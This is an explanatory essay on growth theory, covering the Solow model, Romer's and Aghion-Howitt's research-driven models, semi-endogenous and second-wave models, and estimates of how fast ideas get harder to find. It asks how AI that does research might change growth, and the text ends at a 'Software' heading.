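# Innovation as the source of long-run economic growth, and how AI that does research changes it

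## Why capital alone cannot sustain growth

Economic growth is the rise over time in the goods and services that an economy produces. Growth theory, which studies its causes, traces most of the long rise in living standards to innovation, as people keep finding better ways to use the labour and materials they already have. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a new question for the theory because machines might come to do much of the innovating. Some standard models predict that growth would then accelerate without limit, while others predict that it would change very little. The predictions differ because the models make different assumptions about a few of the ways output, machines and ideas contribute to one another. Economists developed most of the tools for examining these assumptions between the 1950s and the 1990s.

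### Two percent a year

A theory of growth has to explain why the US economy has grown at a steady rate of roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, enough to multiply income per person nearly twentyfold (Jones, 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). Electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that period, but none of them visibly changed the long-run rate, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes, citing Jones. Labour's share of national income has also stayed roughly constant. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, treat these two regularities, which Nicholas Kaldor identified in 1957, as the foundations of growth theory and ask when AI would break them.

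Small differences in a growth rate compound into large differences in income. At 2 percent a year, income doubles every 35 years and multiplies by 2.2 over a 40-year career. At 10 percent, it doubles in a little over 7 years and multiplies by 45 over the same career. At 30 percent, it doubles in about 2.6 years and multiplies by about 36,000. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) sets 30 percent a year as the threshold for "explosive" growth of world output. Debates about present growth concern much smaller changes. The Economic Innovation Group in Washington (EIG, 2026) calculates that a lasting rise in US productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year would leave GDP per person 7 percent higher after a decade.

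### Production and elasticity

A production function gives the output that an economy gets from its inputs. The most common version is the Cobb-Douglas form:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and equipment) and L is labour. A is total factor productivity, or TFP: output per unit of combined capital and labour. The exponent α, which lies between zero and one, is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, meaning the percentage change in output caused by a one percent change in capital. Trammell and Korinek take capital's share of income to be 33 percent, so one third is a reasonable value for α. One percent more capital then raises output by a third of a percent. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent, while doubling both capital and labour doubles output, a property economists call constant returns to scale.

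Under competition, firms pay for each input what its last unit adds to output. In the Cobb-Douglas form, those payments always give capital a share of income equal to its exponent, α, and labour the rest. The shares stay constant because the form fixes the elasticity of substitution (θ), which measures how easily one input replaces another, at exactly one. When θ is below one, the scarce input limits output however much of the other there is. Trammell and Korinek put today's θ between capital and labour at no more than one.

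### The Solow model

An earlier theory by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar assumed that each unit of output needs a fixed amount of capital and a fixed amount of labour. It implied that a country with idle workers could double its growth rate by doubling the fraction of income it saves. Robert Solow recalled in his Nobel lecture that he had found this implausible. His 1956 paper, *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, instead let firms vary the amount of capital per worker.

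The model runs as a loop. Capital and labour produce output, and households save a constant fraction of it, which becomes new capital. Some old capital wears out. Whatever investment remains after replacing it adds to the stock, and the enlarged stock produces next year's output. With A held at one and a constant workforce, a single equation describes capital per worker, k:

change in k = (saving rate × k^α) − (rate of wear × k)

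Solow's original model has a growing workforce instead of wear. New workers need equipment, so they reduce capital per worker just as wear does, and the workforce's growth rate replaces the rate of wear in the equation.

Suppose α is one third, capital wears out at 5 percent a year and households save 20 percent of income. Capital per worker settles at 8 units. Income per worker is the cube root of 8, which is 2; saving is 0.4, and wear is also 0.4, so nothing changes from year to year. Now let the saving rate rise to 30 percent for good. Investment jumps to 0.6, wear is still 0.4, and the capital stock begins to grow by 2.5 percent a year. The equation then gives this path:

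| Years after the rise in saving | Capital per worker | Income per worker | Income growth, percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 2.00 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 2.14 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 2.23 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 13.3 | 2.37 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 14.4 | 2.43 | 0.02 |
| Limit | 14.7 | 2.45 | 0 |

Income ends up 22 percent higher and stays there. An extra unit of capital added 0.083 units of output a year at the start but adds only 0.056 at the end, because each worker already has more machines to tend. Each unit of capital still wears out at the same rate. Once the capital stock reaches 14.7 units, all of the 30 percent of income that households save goes into replacing what wears out. A higher saving rate would cause another temporary rise in growth, but households cannot save more than all of their income, so they cannot sustain growth this way. In *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) wrote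 that the permanent growth rate of output per worker is independent of the saving rate and "depends entirely on the rate of technological progress in the broadest sense."

The conclusion depends on how fast the returns to capital diminish. If α were one, so that output rose in proportion to capital, the extra saving in the example would keep both growing at 2.5 percent a year forever. Economists call this case the AK model, and it helped set off a wave of new growth theory in the 1980s (Jones 2019, *Paul Romer*). Solow had already described a milder exception in 1956, an economy in which returns to capital diminish but never far enough to stop accumulation. This cannot happen with the Cobb-Douglas form and an α below one. The claim that capital alone cannot sustain growth therefore depends on the premise that machines need people to work with them.

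### What the residual measures

Technology can sustain growth because it raises the output of every machine. If A rises by 10 percent in the example, output rises by 10 percent at once. Households save part of the gain, and the additional capital brings the eventual rise in income to about 15 percent. If A keeps growing, it keeps offsetting the diminishing returns to capital, so capital keeps growing too. Economists call this path balanced growth when output, capital and technology each grow at a constant percentage rate. Income per worker then grows at the growth rate of A divided by 1 − α, or one and a half times as fast as A when α is one third.

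Economists cannot observe A directly, so in growth accounting they use the production function to infer it from output, capital and labour. If an economy's output and capital both grow by 3 percent a year and its workforce grows by 1 percent, capital contributes one third of 3 points, or 1 point, and labour contributes two thirds of 1 point, or about 0.67. Together they explain 1.67 points of growth. No measured input explains the remaining 1.33 points, so economists attribute them to growth in TFP, which is why TFP is also called the Solow residual.

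*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) breaks down the 2 percent annual growth in US income per person since 1950. Rising education contributed roughly 0.5 percentage points, and a larger share of the population in work contributed roughly 0.2. Capital only kept pace with output, so the breakdown gives it no separate contribution. TFP contributed the remaining 1.3 points or so, which includes the effect of capital accumulation that technology sets off. Without that effect, the contribution of A, as defined above, is about 0.9 points.

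TFP is a residual, so it includes everything that growth accounting does not measure, and some of that has little to do with invention. TFP in Italy and Spain fell for two decades, which Jones attributes to misallocation, meaning that labour and capital ended up where they produced less than they could have. The US figure probably includes the opposite effect. As discrimination against women and Black Americans declined, more people moved into work that suited their talents. Jones tentatively attributes 0.3 of the 1.3 points to this change, but stresses how uncertain that number is. Gains from better allocation are limited, because an economy cannot do better than put every worker and machine to their best use. Ideas have no such obvious limit, so growth models usually treat A simply as the stock of useful ideas.

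### Why ideas escape the limit

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, gives the example of iron oxide. A century earlier, its only visual use was as a pigment, but by 1990 manufacturers were putting it on plastic tape to make video recordings. The raw material was the same, and the instructions for using it had improved. Romer's argument depends on such instructions being what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use of a design does not limit anyone else's. A machine is rival because two factories cannot use it at the same time. A person's skill is also rival. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and the skill is lost when that person dies, whereas a blueprint can be copied for almost nothing and still be used after its author's death.

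Romer illustrates the consequence with a maker of hard disks. Engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 of them a year. To double its output of storage, the firm builds a second factory and hires another 100 workers, but it does not need to design the drive again. If the engineers had spent 20,000 hours instead, they could have designed a 30-megabyte drive for the same factories, and the two factories together would make three times the original amount of storage. Doubling the design work along with the workers and machines therefore more than doubles output. In the Cobb-Douglas form above, doubling K, L and A together multiplies output by four.

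Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the amount of capital per worker. In Jones's example, one more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet could make any number of workers more productive. As the population grows, the same machines have to be shared among more workers, but all of them can use the same software.

Nonrivalry also makes it hard to pay inventors. If a competitive firm pays workers and machine owners what the last unit of labor or capital adds to its revenue, then under constant returns those payments use up all the revenue, leaving nothing for whoever designed the product. Inventors who work for profit therefore need some power to charge more than the cost of production. Patents and secrecy provide it by making ideas partly excludable, which lets an owner stop others from using a design even though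 their use would not diminish it.

### Growth that slows, holds steady or explodes

Increasing returns make lasting growth possible but do not determine its pace, which depends on how strongly a quantity adds to its own increase. When the rate of change of x equals x to the power p, dividing by x gives a percentage growth rate of x to the power p − 1. If p is below one, percentage growth slows as x gets larger. If p equals one, it stays constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. If p is above one, it keeps rising, and x reaches infinity in finite time. Strictly speaking, only this last case is explosive growth, while a high but constant rate, such as 30 percent a year, is still exponential.

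Capital in the Solow model belongs to the slowing kind. New capital is proportional to k to the power α, so p is one third even before wear brings growth to a halt. In the AK model p is one. The following table compares three values of p, with a constant in front of the equation chosen so that x starts at 1 and grows by 2 percent a year at first:

| Years | x if p = ½ | x if p = 1 | x if p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
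| 25 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 40 | 1.96 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.22 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

For the first 25 years the three paths would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. With p equal to 2, the first doubling takes 25 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years, while the growth rate climbs from 2 percent to 4, 8, 16 and so on. The number of years until the path reaches infinity is 1 divided by the product of p − 1 and the initial growth rate. If p were 1.1, the same 2 percent start would take 500 years to reach infinity, and growth could look ordinary for centuries before then.

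Mathematicians call the point where x becomes infinite a singularity. No physical quantity can reach infinity, so the equation must stop describing the world before then, when some force it leaves out comes to dominate. The best-known example is population. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science* in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot extrapolated two thousand years of growth and found that the number of people would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, describes their fit to 24 historical estimates, which gave a p of about 2. Population was doubling about every 30 years when *Doomsday* was published. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the formula implied a doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

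The exact date, November 13, 2026, was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points to the paper's error bound of five and a half years either way. Still, the formula matched actual population until the 1990s, more than thirty years after its publication, before population fell below the curve. For most of history, more output had supported more people, who produced more output. Davidson argues that this loop explains why world growth accelerated over the past 10,000 years, and that the demographic transition explains why growth in the leading economies then became steady. Birth rates fell as countries grew richer, so rising incomes no longer brought a matching rise in population.

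## How standard models turn research into growth

Solow's model takes the growth of A as given, as if inventions arrived from outside the economy. From 1990 onwards economists built models in which people produce A by doing research, usually for pay, so the number of researchers and the rewards for inventing determine how fast technology improves. Most of these models use some version of one equation, the idea production function:

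new ideas per year = constant × R^λ × A^φ

R is research effort, which for now means the number of researchers, and A is the stock of ideas they already have. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much more researchers discover when more of them work at the same time. If λ is one, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas in a year. If λ is one half, they find only 41 percent more, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past ideas affect how easily researchers find new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and negative if the easy discoveries are gone and the rest take more work.

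### Patents and new varieties

In Romer's 1990 model, researchers design new kinds of machine. A firm buys a design, patents it, manufactures the machine and rents it to the producers of final goods. Skilled people choose between research and manufacturing according to which pays more.

New designs raise productivity by adding variety. Each kind of machine has its own diminishing returns, so adding a truck doesn't change how much another computer adds to output. If α is one third and a worker has 8 units of capital, 8 copies of one machine produce the cube root of 8, or 2. Four units of each of two machines produce twice the cube root of 4, or about 3.2, and one unit of each of eight machines produces 8. Capital is the same in all three cases, so growth accounting would record the whole difference in output as higher TFP.

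With α at one third, the most profitable rent for a patented machine is three times its cost. Firms bid for each new design until its price equals the present value of the profit it will bring, so the profit pays the researchers. A higher interest rate makes future profit worth less today, which moves people out of research and slows growth. In Romer's version, subsidising research speeds up growth but subsidising machines does not, because a machine subsidy raises the value of skilled workers in manufacturing by as much as in research.

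A patent stops others from making the machine, but it does not stop them from learning how it works. In Romer's example, the inventor of the widget can keep rivals from selling widgets, but anyone may study the patent application and use the knowledge to design a "wodget". Romer therefore gives every researcher access to the whole stock of designs. He also assumes that a researcher's output is proportional to that stock, which makes both φ and λ equal to one. Dividing the idea production function by A then removes A from the right-hand side:

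growth rate of A = constant × R

In Romer's model, each researcher's output rises in proportion to the stock of knowledge, so a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate forever. An engineer today may have the same schooling as one who worked a century ago, but is more productive because of everything discovered since. Romer acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model." If each researcher's output rose less than in proportion to the stock of knowledge, people would move from research into manufacturing and growth would slow. Romer assumed proportionality partly for mathematical convenience and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing.

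The equation implies that scale raises growth. Two identical countries would grow more than twice as fast if they were fully integrated than if they had always developed separately, because twice as many skilled people would share one stock of ideas and a larger fraction of them would choose research. Romer stresses that growth depends on the number of skilled people, so a large population alone does not bring fast growth.

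Markets also produce too little research in this model. A new design helps all later researchers, but its inventor earns nothing from that help. The inventor does not collect the full value of the machine either, because a price above cost discourages its use. If α is one third, the patent holder captures only a third of what the design adds to output, net of the cost of the machines.

### Creative destruction

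In Romer's model, each new machine is used alongside the old ones, and nothing becomes obsolete. Romer conceded that this was unrealistic. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt added obsolescence in their 1992 paper *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction*, whose title borrows a phrase from the economist Joseph Schumpeter. In their model, inventors improve existing products and production methods. The firm with the best version holds a patent and earns a monopoly profit until another firm invents something better and takes the market.

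A firm's spending on research depends on how long it expects to profit from an invention before a rival overtakes it. If rivals do little research, a patent brings many years of profit, so more firms try to win one. Their research shortens the time a patent stays profitable and so reduces the reward. Spending settles where these two effects balance, and that level of spending determines the speed of innovation.

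Suppose each improvement raises productivity by 10 percent and the researchers who work on a product find one every five years on average. Productivity then grows by about 2 percent a year. Twice as many researchers would find an improvement every two and a half years, raising growth to about 4 percent. An improvement adds the same percentage however advanced the product already is, which is equivalent to setting φ equal to one, so growth is again proportional to the number of researchers.

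Because new products displace old ones, private firms can do too much research or too little. Suppose a firm earns $100 million a year from the best version of a product, and a rival develops a version worth $1 million a year more to buyers. The rival may take over the entire market and earn $101 million a year, but society gains only $1 million, because the other $100 million previously went to the first firm. Economists call this business stealing, and it can make firms spend more on research than the improvements are worth. A second effect can make them spend too little. The rival's profit ends when another firm displaces it, but society keeps the $1 million gain because the next inventor builds on the rival's work.

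Aghion and Howitt shared one half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for this theory. The economic historian Joel Mokyr received the other half for explaining why sustained growth began when it did. Mokyr argues that before the Industrial Revolution, people often knew that a technique worked but not why, which made it hard to improve. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a background essay for the general public, credits Aghion and Howitt with the first model of creative destruction in general equilibrium. In such a model, research, production, household saving and financial markets must all be consistent with one another, so economists can use it to ask how much research would be best for society. The essay gives no general answer, because the balance between the two effects varies across markets and over time.

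The same essay notes that even when growth is steady, more than a tenth of US companies close every year and about as many open. Akcigit argues in *Creative destruction in economic growth* that the laureates' ideas moved innovation from the margins of growth economics to its centre. The prize honours an explanation of why firms innovate and whom they displace. That explanation does not depend on φ being exactly one, an assumption economists had been debating for thirty years by 2025.

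### More researchers, the same growth

If growth is proportional to the number of researchers, it should rise when their number does, which economists call a scale effect. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial economies contradicts this prediction. The number of US scientists and engineers in research and development had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s. That increase should have raised a growth rate of 2 percent, for example, to at least 10 percent, but US growth had not risen.

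The number of researchers grew partly because the workforce grew and partly because a larger share of workers did research. Jones (2002) reports that the share of US workers in research and development rose from about 0.25% in 1950 to more than 0.75% in 1993.

The prediction would fail even if that share had stayed constant. If the population grows by 1 percent a year and a constant share of people work in research, a φ of one makes the growth rate rise by 1 percent a year, so 2 percent growth becomes 5.4 percent after a century. Growth rises without limit, though it is not explosive in the strict sense, because technology never becomes infinite at a finite date. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, notes that Michael Kremer found such acceleration consistent with the evidence from 1 million BC up to the twentieth century. That evidence is also consistent with a φ below one, so it does not show which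 value is correct.

Jones fixed this problem by letting φ be less than one. Edmund Phelps and William Nordhaus had published similar results in the 1960s, but Jones applied the idea to Romer's model and to the postwar data. The following table shows what happens at different values of φ after the stock of ideas doubles, with λ equal to one.

| φ | New ideas per researcher, compared with before | Researchers needed to keep the growth rate steady | r |
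|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | the same number | no finite value |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times as many | 2 |
| 0 | the same | 2 times as many | 1 |
| −2.125 | 0.23 times | 8.7 times as many | 0.32 |

If φ is 0.5, past discoveries still help researchers, and doubling the stock of ideas lets each researcher find 40 percent more new ones. But those ideas add to a stock twice as large, so a constant number of researchers would produce slower growth. Ideas can therefore become harder to find, in the sense that keeping growth steady takes more researchers, even while each researcher finds more of them.

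The older models can match steady growth alongside a fivefold rise in research effort over four decades only if φ is lowered to well below one. With φ only slightly below one, at 0.95, and research effort growing by 4 percent a year, about the rate needed for that fivefold rise, growth keeps accelerating. If technology starts out growing at 1 percent a year, its growth rate reaches 4.7 percent after 40 years and is still climbing.

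### Growth from growing research

The last column of the table, r, is the returns to research: λ divided by 1 − φ. It connects the growth of research to the growth of technology, and the connection follows from the idea production function in a few steps. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

More researchers raise the numerator, and a larger stock of ideas raises the denominator. On a balanced growth path the growth rate is constant, so the numerator and the denominator must grow at the same percentage rate. Raising a quantity to a power multiplies its growth rate by that power. The numerator therefore grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and the denominator at 1 − φ times the growth rate of A. Setting them equal gives

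λ × growth rate of R = (1 − φ) × growth rate of A

and dividing by 1 − φ gives

growth rate of A = r × growth rate of R

An economy away from this path moves towards it. If technology grows more slowly than the formula implies, the numerator grows faster than the denominator, so growth speeds up. The reverse happens if technology grows faster than the formula implies.

One estimate of r for the US economy as a whole is 0.32. With that value, if research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 0.32 × 4, or about 1.3 percent a year. If research effort grows by only 1 percent a year, technology grows by about 0.3 percent. The constant in the equation affects how advanced technology is at any moment, but not its long-run growth rate.

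The difference between 4 percent and 1 percent matters because the share of people who do research cannot rise forever. Once it stops rising, research effort grows only as fast as the population, unless machines do some of the work. Technology growth would then slow gradually. With λ at one, if growth in research effort fell from 4 to 1 percent, technology growth would fall from 1.28 percent to 0.83 percent after 20 years, 0.59 percent after 50 and 0.44 percent after a century. If research effort stopped growing altogether, technology after a century would still be about 1.7 times as advanced as at the start, instead of 3.6 times, but its growth rate would be approaching zero.

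Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. The growth is endogenous because technology comes from research inside the economy, but only partly, because the long-run rate depends on population growth, which economic policy usually does not control. A research subsidy that would permanently raise growth in Romer's model raises only the level of income in Jones's. The size of that gain also depends on r, because on the balanced path A is proportional to R raised to the power r. A lasting 1 percent increase in research effort therefore eventually makes technology 0.32 percent more advanced.

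### Research spread over more products

Many growth theorists disliked these conclusions and looked for another explanation of why growth had not accelerated. In *Growth without Scale Effects*, Young (1998) drew on S. C. Gilfillan's writing on invention from the 1930s. Young argued that a larger market brings more research, but the additional researchers may produce a greater variety of solutions to similar problems instead of improving any one solution faster. Pietro Peretto, Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson published related models, as did Aghion and Howitt.

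Suppose 1,000 researchers are split evenly among 10 products, and each group of 100 makes production of its product 2 percent more efficient every year. If the population doubles, there are 2,000 researchers, but the larger market also supports 20 products, so each product still has 100 researchers and its efficiency still rises by 2 percent a year. The number of products grows because every inventor needs a monopoly to recover the cost of inventing, and the simplest way to get one is to sell something different. People value variety, so the ten new products raise income per person once, but the growth rate stays the same.

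These models, sometimes called second-wave models, keep several features of Romer's. Growth continues even if the population does not grow, and raising the share of people who do research permanently raises the growth rate. Population growth still makes a constant contribution to growth because it keeps adding variety. Jones points out that scale therefore still matters, although the papers' titles may suggest otherwise. A larger population makes each person richer by raising the level of income instead of its growth rate.

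Jones also shows how much the results depend on exact numbers. The φ for efficiency in each product must be one, as in Romer's model, and the number of products must rise in exact proportion to the population. If products multiply more slowly than people, the number of researchers per product keeps rising and so does growth, which is the original problem. If products multiply faster, research per product falls towards zero. Growth then comes only from the increasing variety of products, at a rate proportional to population growth, as in semi-endogenous models.

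Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, makes a different objection, about waste. If spreading researchers over more products holds growth down, concentrating them should speed it up. In the earlier example with 1,000 researchers, cutting the range from 10 products to 5 would give each product 200 researchers and raise its improvement from 2 percent a year to 4. If losing half the variety were equivalent to losing 30 percent of income, the faster growth would make up for it within 18 years. Society could then halve the range again, and so on.

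Narrowing the range of products can raise output only if large quantities of the remaining products can make up for the missing ones. Second-wave models generally assume that they can, since otherwise an economy with a constant population and a fixed range of products would lose a great deal by not adding new ones. Taken literally, almost all of these models imply that shrinking the range fast enough would produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time. That result requires an infinitely divisible range of products and researchers who can switch between them instantly. Although more realistic assumptions would weaken it, Trammell argues that any country, firm or charity could still make enormous gains by funding research on a narrow range of goods, yet nobody seems to have found such gains.

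Trammell's *Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety* formalizes the argument. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates the size of the waste. Under standard assumptions, permanently cutting variety to early modern levels would do as much good as multiplying the level of consumption about a hundredfold. The paper concludes that the spread of research over more products is not the main reason growth has failed to accelerate.

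The objection does not apply to Young's model, which assumes that adding researchers to a product achieves very little. In Trammell's summary, progress on a product rises only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers. Spreading researchers across many products therefore wastes little. *The Extreme Inefficiency* calls this assumption empirically questionable and says it comes close to ruling out scale effects by assumption.

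The effect of automation depends on which answer is right. In semi-endogenous models, growth is slow because workers and researchers are scarce, so it can become explosive once machines can do enough of both kinds of work. Suppose instead that Young is right and that no amount of research can improve a product's efficiency faster than some maximum rate. Trammell finds such a limit fairly plausible, since perhaps no team of any size could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Full automation would then let machines build more machines, and their growth rate would rise by a fixed percentage each year. If the number of machines at first grew by 10 percent a year and their efficiency improved by 2 percent a year, the growth rate of machines would reach 20 percent after about 35 years and 40 percent after about 70. Growth would keep speeding up, but output would never become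 infinite in a finite time.

Even that acceleration might not happen if machines did the research but not the production. Trammell and Korinek find that growth rates can remain bounded when only research is automated, if something in the research process limits how much can be achieved by doing more work at the same time.

The other possibility is that the waste is real and that growth could have been explosive for generations if researchers had worked on fewer products. AI researchers could then bring very fast growth by coordinating their choice of projects better than competing firms do, even if they were no more numerous or intelligent than human researchers were generations ago and built nothing themselves. Trammell considers this possibility much less plausible.

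Trammell's best guess is that most, but not all, of the long fall in progress per researcher happened because ideas got harder to find. Nearly all the models of AI and growth that Trammell surveys use the semi-endogenous approach, including Davidson's work and Trammell's work with Korinek. Trammell thinks this is partly an accident, because Jones has long been interested in AI and several people who built the later models happen to find the approach convincing. The objection about waste is a good reason to prefer the semi-endogenous approach to most second-wave models, but it doesn't apply to a second-wave model with severe limits on how fast any one product can improve. In that model, AI research does much less for growth.

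### If the number of researchers doubled

The models differ most clearly in how they respond to a sudden doubling of research effort. Suppose technology is growing by 1.28 percent a year and λ is one. In the models of Romer and of Aghion and Howitt, a constant number of researchers produces that growth. In Jones's model with r at 0.32, it requires a research workforce that grows by 4 percent a year, and the workforce keeps growing at that rate after the doubling. The table shows the level of technology in both cases, relative to its level without the doubling.

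| Years after doubling | Growth with φ = 1, percent a year | Gain in level | Growth with r = 0.32, percent a year | Gain in level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.56 | 0% | 2.56 | 0% |
| 10 | 2.56 | 14% | 1.93 | 10% |
| 20 | 2.56 | 29% | 1.65 | 15% |
| 50 | 2.56 | 90% | 1.37 | 22% |
| 100 | 2.56 | 260% | 1.29 | 24% |
| Limit | 2.56 | none | 1.28 | 25% |

Growth doubles at once in both cases. With φ equal to one, it stays doubled and the gain in technology keeps growing without limit. In the semi-endogenous model, the burst uses up the easier ideas sooner, so growth returns to 1.28 percent and technology ends up 25 percent more advanced than it would have been. If λ were one half and r still 0.32, growth would jump only to 1.8 percent, but the burst would fade more slowly and end in the same 25 percent gain. The levels of technology in the two models differ by only about 4 percent after ten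 years, so a surge in growth soon after AI systems joined the research workforce would not show whether the faster rate was permanent.

In second-wave models, the effect of adding researchers depends on where they come from. If their number doubles because the whole population doubles, the number of products doubles too, and growth returns to its old rate after a one-time gain from variety. If AI doubles the number of researchers while the population and the range of products stay the same, each product gets twice the research and growth is permanently higher, as in Romer's model. If firms instead use the new researchers to launch more products, the faster growth would fade as the range expanded. And if Young is right that adding researchers to a single product achieves little, growth would barely change even at first.

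## How quickly ideas get harder to find

On a balanced growth path, technology grows r times as fast as research effort, so economists can estimate r from two growth rates:

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this ratio to AI research. The ratio gives r without separate values for λ and φ, which are rarely distinguishable in smooth data. For example, an r of 0.32 could mean that λ is 1 and φ is about −2.1, or that λ is 0.5 and φ is about −0.6.

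The ratio can misstate r when growth is not steady. In the earlier example, where growth in research effort fell from 4 percent a year to 1 percent, technology was still growing by 0.83 percent a year 20 years later. Dividing 0.83 by 1 would give an r of 0.83, although the true value was 0.32. If growth in research effort has recently risen, the ratio is too low, because growth in technology has not yet caught up. These errors fade sooner when research effort grows faster. With λ at one, a small gap between actual and steady growth halves in about 17 years if research effort grows by 4 percent a year, but in about eight months if it triples every year, roughly its recent pace at leading AI companies.

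### The US economy

The figure of 0.32 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as the percentage growth of technology divided by the number of effective researchers. In Romer's model, research productivity is constant.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts effective researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. If spending rises tenfold while those earnings rise fivefold, the number of effective researchers doubles. Research budgets also pay for equipment and materials, so the result is the number of people the whole budget could have hired. Less able researchers count for less if they earn less. For the economy as a whole, spending means US investment in "intellectual property products" in the national accounts. Most of this is research and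 development, but it also includes software, books, music and films.

In the 2017 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues report that the number of effective researchers rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3 percent a year. TFP growth nearly halved over the same period, so research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1 percent a year. Research productivity rose slightly in the 1990s, when TFP growth briefly recovered, but it still fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s.

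TFP growth averaged about 1.65 percent a year in these data, so the simple ratio gives an r of 1.65/4.3, or 0.38. That ratio leaves out the slowdown in TFP growth. To account for the slowdown, the estimate of 0.32 compares the fall in research productivity with the rise in TFP. Research productivity fell by about 3.1 percent (5.1/1.65) for each 1 percent rise in TFP. If λ is one, 1 − φ equals 3.1 and r is 1/3.1, or 0.32. If λ is three quarters, r falls only to 0.31.

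Other choices affect r more. The average college graduate may have become less able as more Americans went to college. If so, average graduate earnings understate how much pay rose for people of the same ability. In their *Online Appendix* (2019), Bloom and colleagues make a rough correction by adding one percentage point to annual wage growth, which slows the growth of research effort and raises r to 0.4. Jones tentatively suggests that 0.3 of every 1.3 percentage points of TFP growth came from better use of people's talents. Ideas would then have contributed only 1.0 point, lowering r to about 0.25.

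The United States also uses inventions from abroad. The number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose 3.4-fold between 1981 and the mid-2010s. According to the appendix, the estimated fall in research productivity is about as large or larger when researchers in other countries are included.

### Chips, crops and medicines

National figures cannot rule out the second-wave models, in which research effort grows only because the number of products grows, so Bloom and colleagues also measured research on individual products.

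The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35 percent a year, compounded continuously. The researchers added up the research spending of about 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, using patent records to estimate how much of the spending at conglomerates such as IBM went to semiconductors. Effective research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or by 6.8 percent a year, while the pace of doubling stayed about the same. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, but r, the growth rate of transistor counts divided by the growth rate of research effort, is 35 divided by 6.8, or about 5.

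The value of r for chips is high because the fall in research productivity, though large, was small compared with the progress made. Chip density rose about three-million-fold in those 43 years. Each time density doubles, the industry needs about 15 percent more researchers to keep density growing at the same rate, whereas the US economy needs 8.7 times as many researchers each time its TFP doubles.

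The table gives r for a wider range of cases. It uses the faster wage growth from the appendix, which raises r from 5 to 6 for chips and from 0.32 to 0.4 for the whole economy. The ranges for crops come from using both a narrower and a broader measure of research spending.

| What improves | Period | Fall in research productivity, percent a year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 5.8 | 6 |
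| TFP in chip manufacturing | 1975–2011 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Sales of US listed firms | three decades | 10.1 | 1 |
| TFP in US agriculture | 1970–2007 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| TFP in the US economy | 1930–2015 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 2.3 to 5.1 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 3.4 to 6.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 5.2 to 8.9 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

Yields of the main US crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while spending on better seeds and crop protection grew much faster. Cotton is an exception, because its research productivity fell by 2.4 percent a year with the narrower measure of spending but rose by 2.3 percent a year with the broader one. The claim in the 2020 paper's abstract that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look" is therefore slightly too strong.

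In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared falls in deaths from cancer and heart disease with the number of scientific publications on each disease, and found that research productivity fell about as fast as it did for seeds. They also counted new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Between 1970 and 2014, drug companies' research effort rose ninefold, while approvals per effective researcher fell by a factor of five. That fall had reached a factor of 11 in 2007, before approvals recovered. Approval counts do not give a value of r because they do not measure the percentage by which medicine improved.

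These cases make it hard to defend the assumption in most second-wave models that research productivity is constant within each product. They also show that r varies across technologies. Even for one technology, the estimate depends on which research is included. For Moore's law, the narrowest industry-wide measure of research gives an r of 7.3 and the broadest gives 4.6. Counting only Intel's relevant research gives 2.6, but Intel accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its spending grew far faster than the industry's.

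### Software

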